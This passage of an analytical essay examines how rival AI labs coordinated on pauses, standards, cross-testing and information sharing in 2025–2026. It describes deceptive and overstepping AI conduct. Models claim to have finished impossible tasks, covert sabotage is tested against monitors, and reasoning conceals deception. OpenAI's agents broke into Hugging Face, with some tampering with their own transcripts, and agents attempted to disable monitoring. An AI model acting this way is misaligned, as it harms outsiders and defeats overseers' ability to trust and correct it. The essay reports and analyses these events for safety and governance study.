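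OpenAI decides which projects count as value-aligned and how close they are. It does not appear to have ever invoked the clause, even for Anthropic, which some of its own safety researchers founded. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a memo of 30 November 2026 that gives OpenAI's current position, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that developers "must continue to compete commercially and nationally" while agreeing on common standards. They want an industry in which many companies succeed, and they don't mention the Charter's promise to help a rival finish first.

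Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

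This is very close to what Armstrong and colleagues' formula predicts, because a leader can take precautions in proportion to its lead. Under the old policy, Anthropic promised to ignore the incentive to cut precautions when its lead was small. Anthropic may have been right that a pause by one company would achieve little if others carried on, but the promise was interesting mainly because it covered that situation. A policy that applies only when the company is comfortably ahead will tend to lapse when the race is closest, which is also when the risk is highest in the model.

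By June Anthropic had made another promise, to slow down if its rivals did. Lawfare quotes what appears to be the same statement, in which a leading lab expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did likewise. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* called it "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that one of the rivals would always refuse. That may be too cynical, since conditional promises are usually how people start to cooperate when nobody wants to go first. But they need a way to verify that the others have acted.

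### Pausing alone in 2026

The labs did sometimes stop work to their own disadvantage. In July, Axios reported Altman as saying that the Hugging Face break-in, the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", had forced OpenAI to pause model training. On 18 August OpenAI said that for two weeks it had stopped some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. In September, after further trouble with its agents, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI says this pause came at "a real competitive cost" but gives no figure.

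OpenAI did all this without any agreement, and in the simple version of the race a company with close rivals would not have done it. But the pauses are weaker evidence of self-sacrifice than they may seem, because each followed an incident in OpenAI's own systems. A company whose agents are attacking outsiders may face lawsuits or new laws, which are reasons to stop even if it doesn't care about humanity's long-term future. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Its conduct suggests that companies will pause to deal with a visible failure, but it doesn't show whether they will pause for a danger that hasn't yet embarrassed them.

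Anthropic's delay that autumn comes closer to testing this. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next leading model, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it. Anthropic had also moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. It would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable.

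Tech Trenches doubts that this hurt Anthropic much. Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its share-sale documents of 26 October, before the headlines appeared. It had also released new products as usual on 22 September and 9 November. Its shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though Tech Trenches admits that index funds had to buy the stock that day. Tech Trenches also complains that nobody outside Anthropic could see the original date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule.

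The complaint about secrecy is probably too strong. Six METR researchers have worked inside Anthropic since October and might be able to confirm when a training run begins, if the company lets them publish that. But the writer is right that Anthropic can end the delay whenever it likes. Amodei gave his best example of a sacrifice for safety in October, when he wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. If so, that was a larger sacrifice than the delay, and Anthropic made it in the same year that it abandoned its formal promise to pause.

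### Plans for pausing together

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, sets out five steps by which several labs could pause together. Developers, or outsiders acting for them, test models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development. Other developers then learn of the failure and pause related work. The developers analyse the dangerous capability and put precautions in place. They resume the paused work once they have met agreed safety thresholds.

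A pause of this kind removes much of the reason to hide a bad test result, because the lab that finds the problem is no longer the only one to stop. But a lab that has fallen behind might then welcome a rival's failure because it stops the leader, and a leader might avoid the tests most likely to stop everyone. Much depends on who runs the tests and who decides that a model has failed.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the plan. In the weakest, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure encourages it. In another, developers agree among themselves to pause. In a third, they all appoint one auditor and promise to stop if any model fails its tests. In the strictest, the law requires the tests and the pause. They think the idea is promising but see antitrust law as a serious obstacle to the versions that rely on private agreement.

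In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming growth in AI abilities to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. The petition itself was more restrained. It said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them (Fortune, 2026). It does not commit any company to slowing down, and the signatories could disagree about when to use such tools.

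By early September Altman was telling his staff that OpenAI might slow down, perhaps with several other labs, although some of them might refuse. Ghaffary and Metz also report in *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps on 12 September. Labs would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, and democracies would then try to reach terms with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first, which lets outsiders watch but doesn't slow progress. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) makes this criticism, pointing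 out that every step in the plan that would slow progress depends on somebody else.

Amodei also argued that a slowdown would be worth having now, although he thinks it made little sense in 2023. Models were then too weak to act in the world or to deceive anyone effectively, so researchers could have learned little from extra time. He compares studying those models for safety to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thinks another year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. This is a prediction about how productive safety research would be, and he doesn't estimate how much of the risk would remain.

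### Who would decide when to stop

On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, Anthropic and OpenAI published proposals within hours of each other. Both want AI companies to show that they have adequate safeguards before going beyond certain capability levels, but the two disagree about who should enforce this.

In the second part of his essay, Amodei asks for legislation because "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Public agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block dangerous ones. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. This delay is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. A regulator could also stop a company from training or deploying a model above a capability threshold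 without matching safeguards.

Amodei still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead, AI has great benefits and he thinks developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. The answer would help show whether Amodei would want to keep developing AI even without rivals. Mowshowitz supports most of the proposals but worries that a determined company could satisfy a law by writing a risk assessment that looked thorough but changed nothing.

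David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture" and thinks its costs would hurt small firms most, according to an Axios article that Ya Libnan reposted.

Altman and Brockman want the labs to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and to raise those limits as safety techniques improve. They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word in a text. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the memo doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

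Pachocki has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between labs, and that it misses improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't reproduce OpenAI's figures, which come from the company's internal code. Still, OpenAI has promised to publish its progress on this measure, even though competitors could use the information. Judging by Armstrong and colleagues' model, this could backfire by showing rivals how much they would have to risk to catch up. If the labs want limits based on capability, however, they will need a common measure, and one of them will have to be the first to publish its results.

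Any limit on speed would also be hard to check. Amodei compares a "speed limit" on self-improvement to the SALT agreements, under which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express' columnist replies that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. He prefers the example of the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests because countries couldn't reliably detect them from a distance. By the same reasoning, AI companies might begin with a rule that outsiders can check, such as a waiting period that evaluators inside each lab could observe, and leave limits on the overall rate of progress until later.

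Nearly all of this remained voluntary at the end of November. The labs had signed an accord at the White House on 29 September promising to police themselves, but the Axios article says that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement. It also says that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their strongest internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

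### The proposed Standards Authority

The labs' most concrete joint plan is a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. By late September they were planning to go ahead without it. People familiar with the plan hoped the body would launch by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

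The Authority still seems to be a plan. The three companies had apparently not announced its launch by early December 2026, and in their memo of 30 November, Altman and Brockman call for shared standards without mentioning a body that already sets them.

Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokers. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine them or expel them from the business. It can do this because federal law requires most brokerage firms to join and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. A firm that dislikes a ruling can't simply resign and carry on trading.

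Without similar backing in law, a lab could leave the AI Authority as soon as its rules became expensive. The founders could make leaving more costly by signing contracts with financial penalties or by persuading large customers to buy only from members, though both would draw antitrust scrutiny. They would also have to deal with companies that never joined. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the leader's level of safety depends on how much risk the team behind it will take, so an agreement among three front-runners would protect them from one another's risk-taking but not from that of a determined fourth company.

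## What rival labs and research groups share and withhold

Labs that agree to slow down give up time and probably money. Telling a rival about a safety problem usually means giving up much less, so if competing labs can cooperate on anything, they should be able to cooperate on this. They do share some of what they learn, but they also withhold a good deal, sometimes to protect their products and sometimes because they think the information is dangerous.

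### Why a lab might give away safety findings

Labs have a commercial reason to share safety findings more readily than capability findings, which are discoveries about how to make models more able. If ChatGPT can't fix a customer's software and Claude can, the customer will notice within minutes and may switch. Serious safety failures are rare, so they are harder to compare. A company that hears of ChatGPT blackmailing somebody can't easily check that Claude never would, and may decide not to use AI at all. One lab's failure can therefore hurt its competitors, which gives them a reason to help prevent it.

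Suppose a scandal at one lab would cost each of four labs $4 million in lost business, and a test that would prevent it costs $10 million to develop. No single lab will pay for the test, because that lab would save only $4 million, although the four together would save $16 million. But if one of them has already developed the test for some other purpose, it gains by giving it away. On this simple account, labs would share safety research fairly freely but still do too little of it.

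The account assumes that people can tell a safety finding from a capability finding, and often they can't. Customers dislike a model that turns down harmless requests, so research on when a model should refuse improves the product as well as its safety. A model that invents fewer facts is safer and also sells better. A lab that warns its rivals that its new model could help someone design a weapon also reveals how capable the model is, and according to the race model, this knowledge can itself make a close race more dangerous.

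### How Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, the most detailed public example of sharing between rivals. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's findings, and OpenAI (2025) published its own results on the same day, 27 August.

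Anthropic tested OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, as well as o3 and o4-mini, which reason in writing before they answer. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies worked through an API, the interface software developers use, and each relaxed some of the filters outside its own models that would have interfered with the tests. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research helped arrange the exercise. The companies exchanged results before publishing to reduce the chance of a serious misunderstanding.

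Most of Anthropic's work relied on an automated tester, a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual refusals. Starting from 250 instructions, it invented situations, wrote system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and played the user. Another copy of Opus 4 then scored the conversations, usually without being told which model had produced them. The misuse scores are averages from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Researchers also read transcripts because the automatic scores were not completely reliable.

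Bowman and colleagues found no model from either company to be egregiously misaligned. On most tests, o3 did as well as Claude or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, especially on misuse. They often gave detailed help with plainly harmful requests when a system prompt encouraged it, and in most cases the tester only had to ask. Claude Opus 4 sometimes did the same but complied less readily.

Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, agreeing with users and praising them too much. In the worst conversations, a model first urged a user with apparent delusions to seek help, then encouraged the delusions a few turns later. This happened most with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. But o3 refused inappropriately in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

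Anthropic published a test result that made its own models look more dangerous than OpenAI's. The test measures how often a model can complete both an ordinary task and a secret harmful one without a second, monitoring model noticing. Claude succeeded at the hidden sabotage considerably more often than OpenAI's models did. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to their own software, which discarded the OpenAI models' hidden reasoning between turns and so made them less competent.

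OpenAI's tests of Claude gave similarly mixed results. Both Claude models followed a developer's instructions very well when a user tried to override them, and they matched o3's perfect score on a test of keeping a password secret. They did somewhat worse than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. But after reading many of the apparent failures, OpenAI's staff concluded that most of this gap came from the automatic grader, which tended to mark a tactful redirection as a failure and a blunt refusal as a success.

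The two companies' models also handled uncertainty differently. Without web access, Claude declined to answer up to 70% of factual questions. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but it also made up more answers. Which approach is safer depends on what the user does with a wrong answer.

To test for deception, OpenAI ran 13 scenarios that it had designed with Apollo, each 100 times. In one, testers gave a model an impossible programming task to see whether it would claim to have finished. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of deceptive behaviour. Overall, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had almost the same rates, and letting a model reason first did not consistently make it more honest.

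### What the companies learned, and what they could not compare

The two reports only modestly support advocates' hope that this kind of testing will let a rival catch what a company's own staff have missed. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its existing priorities. It found the tests on unusual subjects most novel, such as whether a model will report wrongdoing to outsiders or drift into spiritual language in very long conversations. Anthropic wrote that it had learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results and gained new evidence on problems such as robustness, but it did not name a serious fault that its own tests had missed.

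One possible explanation is that all the models had been on sale for some time, so users had already had many chances to discover their worst behavior. Another is that a company might prefer to fix an embarrassing fault before describing it. In either case, testing released models was a fairly easy version of the exercise, and a rival might find more in a model that nobody outside the company had used.

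The design of Anthropic's tests also ruled out an exact ranking of the models. Anthropic ran most of the tests in software built for Claude, which made OpenAI's models write their commands to other programs as ordinary text instead of in their usual format. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with these commands in about 6% of all transcripts. Anthropic could not use any test that required OpenAI's private reasoning text, and it left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model at the time, because Anthropic's tools did not support that model well.

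OpenAI's tests had a different bias. Its staff had found many of the hardest prompts by attacking OpenAI's own models, then reused them unchanged on Claude. The prompts were therefore good at exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models but might have missed others in Claude. Both companies warned against precise comparisons for reasons like these. A fair ranking would need a tester equally familiar with both companies' systems. OpenAI suggested that independent evaluators, such as government institutes, could help by standardising the testing software.

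### Attempts to repeat the exercise

Anthropic and OpenAI do not appear to have published a second round by early December 2026, though they discussed one. On 21 September, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* described talks that had begun before that summer's security incidents. Other outlets disagreed about where the talks stood. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* and Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, treat them as ongoing. But Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, claims that the companies dropped the deal after it had reached the contract stage. The word "neared" in The Information's headline fits a stalled deal better than one about to close, though the companies may have returned to it since.

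The proposed agreement would have been legally binding. It would have given each company API access to the other's commercial models and barred each from keeping the other's data. It would have excluded unreleased models, which was also the main limitation in 2025. The reason may have been the antitrust risk of letting a competitor see them early.

Bowman and colleagues had never expected such exercises to become a large part of Anthropic's testing. They take a lot of organising, and the testers have to work with models they don't know well. Anthropic preferred to publish its tests so that any developer or outside group could run them. It was already releasing several, including the one for hidden sabotage. Published tests reach far more people than a private exchange between two companies. But a developer can train a model to pass them, either deliberately or by accidentally including them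 in its training data, and a good score then means much less.

### When Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude

On 1 August 2025, after the testing ended but before the results came out, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using its programming tool, Claude Code, before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that AI companies routinely test one another's systems to measure progress and improve safety. It called the decision disappointing and pointed out that Anthropic still had access to OpenAI's models.

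Anthropic made an exception for benchmarking and safety evaluations but did not clarify whether OpenAI would qualify, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. OpenAI had reportedly compared Claude with its own models on coding, creative writing, and how they handled subjects such as self-harm and child abuse. A company can use comparisons on such sensitive subjects both to make its model safer and to improve its product. Under Anthropic's terms, the company being tested decides which tests count as safety work.

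Two months earlier, Anthropic had cut off most of Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the coding-tool company. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", though he also mentioned a shortage of computing power. Windsurf was a customer, not a safety partner, but an outside researcher who relies on a lab's commercial service could lose access just as abruptly.

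The dispute did not stop the joint project. Both companies published their results less than four weeks after the ban, and each thanked the other. This fits the view that rivals can fight over customers and still cooperate on a specific task. The evidence would have been stronger if the ban had come before the tests, when either company could have refused to begin.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

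The joint evaluation involved two companies and ended after one round. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up in July 2023, runs a permanent information exchange among six: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. SpaceXAI and the leading Chinese developers do not take part.

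The agreement covers three categories of information:

- flaws in models, such as a new jailbreak or a way of corrupting training data
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, and the people who might be behind them
- "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act without human control

Before the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum had arranged briefings on material that members were publishing anyway, including several jailbreaks that Anthropic had found. The agreement lets members exchange information they would not publish. They may use what they receive only for the safety and security purposes listed in the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), such as building better safeguards, designing tests and detecting intruders.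 The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

Limits on how members use shared information are hard to enforce. For example, members may use it to create artificial training data that closes a known safety gap. This is sensible, but a company could not easily prove that the data had improved nothing else about its model.

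Suppose each of the six companies has a 20% chance of discovering a particular flaw in a given month, independently of the others. Sharing discoveries would raise each company's chance of knowing about the flaw by the end of the month from 20% to about 74% (1 − 0.8⁶). But if each company that knows about the flaw has a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak also rises, from 2% with one company to about 11% with six. Sharing is probably worth that risk if the companies can fix the flaw quickly, but it may not be if nobody knows how to fix it.

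In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had shared collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and improved safety procedures. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests whose purpose could be harmless or harmful. The Forum planned a pilot with companies outside its membership, starting with other developers of frontier models. In May it was still working on that expansion and also wanted to explore exchanges with governments.

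Outsiders cannot check how much the members share. The Frontier Model Forum says that the exchange has led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it does not describe any of them, say how many warnings were sent or name the companies that sent them. Its public description would fit equally well if one member did nearly all the sharing or if all six contributed equally. The Forum could publish the number of warnings, the proportion that were new to the recipients and the typical time to a fix, without revealing any flaws.

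The Forum acknowledges that companies withhold information because they fear penalties from regulators, legal liability and losing ground to competitors. It therefore wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from incident reporting, in which the law requires companies to notify an authority after certain events. It argues that companies would tell nobody about a near miss if telling a competitor could oblige them to tell the government. That is plausible, but the separation would also suit the Forum's members by keeping many near misses from regulators. Aviation, which the Forum cites as a model, has found a compromise. American pilots who report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA get some protection from penalties, but accidents must still be reported.

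In November 2026 ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral, made broader promises when they joined six governments in the "Paris call for AI safety and security". They agreed to give early warnings and to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and risks. Google and Meta, which both take part in the Forum's confidential exchange, had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. It is also unclear how anyone would enforce the declaration.

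The proposed Standards Authority would also write rules for how labs report safety incidents, according to 李 in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and thought companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies to answer public concern. Common rules would at least let outsiders notice when a lab had reported nothing for a year.

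### Safety groups that keep their own research private

Some safety researchers withhold their work because they fear it would help people build dangerous AI sooner. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced that most of its new research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that staff would keep results inside the institute unless they specifically decided to release them. MIRI's researchers were trying to clear up basic confusions about how intelligent systems work, and thought that an insight might be as useful to people building such systems as to people trying to make them safe. They also wanted to be able to follow an idea without first deciding whether it would be safe to publish.

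About two years later, MIRI said that the main research it had begun in this period had made too little progress and that it was changing its strategy. It had kept most of the work private to protect discoveries, but few came. The secrecy also meant that other researchers could learn little about which approaches had failed or why, so somebody may since have spent months on an idea that MIRI had already ruled out. Critics could not point out mistakes while the work was going on, either. This does not show that secrecy caused the failure, because research on hard problems often fails when it is done in public too.

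Conjecture, a London company that began work on AI safety in 2022, published a more detailed policy that July. It mainly covered information that could speed up AI capabilities. Projects could be secret (shared only with named individuals), private (shared only with a particular group, such as the company's staff) or public. Conjecture hoped that other organisations would adopt similar rules, so that they could trust one another with sensitive work. If a lab and a nonprofit both know what "private" means, they can at least discuss an idea without publishing it, whereas MIRI's default kept most ideas within MIRI.

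### Labs that publish less about their models

The labs have also become more secretive, and their motives are harder to separate. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, left out the model's size, its design and how the company assembled its training data. OpenAI cited both competition and safety. Both reasons may have been sincere, but a company that would lose money by publishing will more readily accept safety arguments for secrecy.

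Google DeepMind, which had long published much of its work, also became stricter about publication. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was waiting six months to release generative AI papers it considered strategically important. One person told the newspaper that DeepMind had blocked a paper about vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because releasing it might look like hostile retaliation. Somebody close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws. If the first account is right, DeepMind kept a safety finding from the public to avoid a quarrel, which complicates the case for better relations between labs.

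Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that companies do much of the research on testing alignment internally and publish it late or not at all. They think this creates blind spots. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that much safety testing was still taking place inside the companies in November 2026. But the labs do publish some of their methods. That month, Anthropic released a paper arguing that tests based on a single question can miss harmful behaviour that emerges over a longer conversation. In October, OpenAI described how it tests its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by AI agents to disable them.

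### A joint paper on models' written reasoning

Researchers from competing labs can also write papers together. In July 2025 a large group from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, universities and independent organisations published a paper on monitoring the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. The group argued that this monitoring is a valuable but fragile way to catch a model planning something harmful. A model working on a difficult problem often has to write down its intermediate steps, which a person or another model can read. But further training could make the text less faithful to what the model is doing, and new kinds of model might reason without using words. The group asked developers to measure how well their models' reasoning could be monitored and to consider the results when training and releasing models.

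The joint evaluation included deception scenarios from OpenAI. When o3 was about to lie in one of them, it typically wrote that in its reasoning. Claude Opus 4's reasoning was harder to interpret, because it often avoided words associated with deception while acting deceptively. This difference is perhaps the strongest argument in either report for comparing models across companies, because a lab that had studied only o3 might have become too confident that a monitor would catch a lying model by reading its reasoning.

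Researchers at rival labs can write a paper together more easily than the labs can agree on restraint. By September 2026 people were worrying about "recurrent depth", which lets a model process a question repeatedly before it writes anything. According to Mint, the technique can make models more capable but also harder to monitor. A lab that gave it up to keep its models' reasoning readable might fall behind one that used it. The researchers could agree on the danger and publish their reasons, but their paper did not commit their employers to giving up anything.

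### Secrecy, openness and who decides

The case against secrecy is strongest for tests and for evidence about how models behave. When labs keep these private, each has to rediscover the same faults on its own, and the public has to trust the companies' claims that their models are safe. If OpenAI had published its jailbreak scores without mentioning the grader's mistakes, readers would have had no reason to doubt the scores. Outside researchers can find errors like these only when labs publish their tests.

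Publishing research can also cause harm, partly to people who had no say in the decision. Anyone can use a published jailbreak until the developer fixes it. A published training method can help every lab build more capable models, and nobody can take it back if it turns out to be dangerous. Sharing the method confidentially with rival labs does little to reduce that risk, since they are the organisations most able to use it.

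Researchers can often publish a finding without the dangerous detail. Bowman and colleagues report which models gave harmful help and how readily, but leave out the instructions, so readers can't judge whether the instructions would have worked. A tester can also tell the affected lab about a flaw first, warn other labs whose models may share it, and publish once they have had time to fix it. Software companies have long handled security flaws in much this way. This approach works less well for a problem such as deception, which no lab can simply patch. Waiting for a complete fix could mean never publishing, so the tester and the lab need to agree on a publication date at the start.

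The lab that holds the information usually decides whether to share it, and that lab also has the most to lose from an embarrassing disclosure. Even at MIRI, which had no product to protect, close colleagues of the people who produced a result decided whether to release it. An outside reviewer could see the withheld material and say publicly whether the reasons for withholding it were good, without revealing what it was. The labs would have to let the reviewer disagree with them in public, but they would not have to trust one another.

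## How labs and funders affect what outside researchers can say

An outside reviewer can see what a lab withholds only if the lab agrees, and the lab can attach conditions. Funders have similar power because few researchers can spend years on a question that nobody will pay for. Labs and funders may therefore gain some influence over what outside researchers study and publish.

A lab can influence what outside evaluators say without suppressing any findings. It can choose evaluators it expects to get along with, or limit them to questions whose answers it doesn't fear. Evaluators who want to be invited back may soften their wording. Rumman Chowdhury, a US science envoy for AI under President Biden, told Reuters that evaluators know their access "comes at a cost", even if nobody says so.

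### The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved when they broke into Hugging Face. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the conditions the three researchers worked under in unusual detail, so it is a good case for judging how independent such work can be.

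OpenAI first invited the researchers to its offices for two days at the end of July. They could read the agents' logs only on the premises, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied another, overlapping set of 1,196. To check how complete the records were, the researchers took 100 random messages between agents and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had the vast majority of the relevant activity.

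Cotra said the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that they only understood how the agents had organised themselves on the last day. Without the extra days, they could have written an honest report after two days that missed much of what had happened, and they had no right to insist on more time.

OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. OpenAI chose the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, the origins of the behaviour in training, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thought the break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was. OpenAI's own report covered the whole two months in less depth, and METR didn't see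 it before publication.

The researchers could not run the model mainly responsible for the attack. OpenAI told them it had deactivated the model and closed it to its own researchers as well. A day before reaching the agreement, METR had published a proposal for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The team could run GPT-5.6 Sol, another of the models involved, but the investigation did not cover the role of training.

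METR took no payment, but the team used roughly $400,000 of free OpenAI credits. The three people on the team had six days to review more than a thousand extremely long transcripts, so they had AI agents do much of the reading. They relied largely on Sol, although its own behaviour was part of what they were investigating. Wijk said the AI analysis was "very credulous" and the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it.

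OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the engagement's scope and terms. The private version of the report had more than a hundred direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, and the researchers paraphrased some of the others. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. According to METR, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

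The researchers also admit in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, and that this affected their judgment calls while drafting, editing and redacting. They stand by their conclusions, but readers can't know which sentences would otherwise have been different. Even so, they reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that some had tampered with their own transcripts, findings a company would be unlikely to choose to publicise. OpenAI probably limited public knowledge more by controlling the scope than by controlling the wording.

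Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, doesn't accept that trade secrets justify such limits. She pointed out that outside inspectors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property. But METR was there by invitation, without the legal authority those inspectors usually have.

### The talks over embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for embedded evaluators who could publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish.

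The companies worried that people working inside one lab would take its secrets to another. They discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators, and stopping anyone embedded at one lab from working at a rival at the same time. Reuters also saw an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are normal for contractors in the technology industry, but they are more of a problem here because the facts that show how dangerous a model is, such as how quickly it is improving, may also be the facts a competitor most wants.

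Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether there had been major redactions.

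The evaluators had made their own demands in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the labs and protection from retaliation.

Anthropic and METR were the first to reach an agreement. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that, under the terms announced on 15 October, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing the redacted text. One person said that Anthropic had become more open during the talks.

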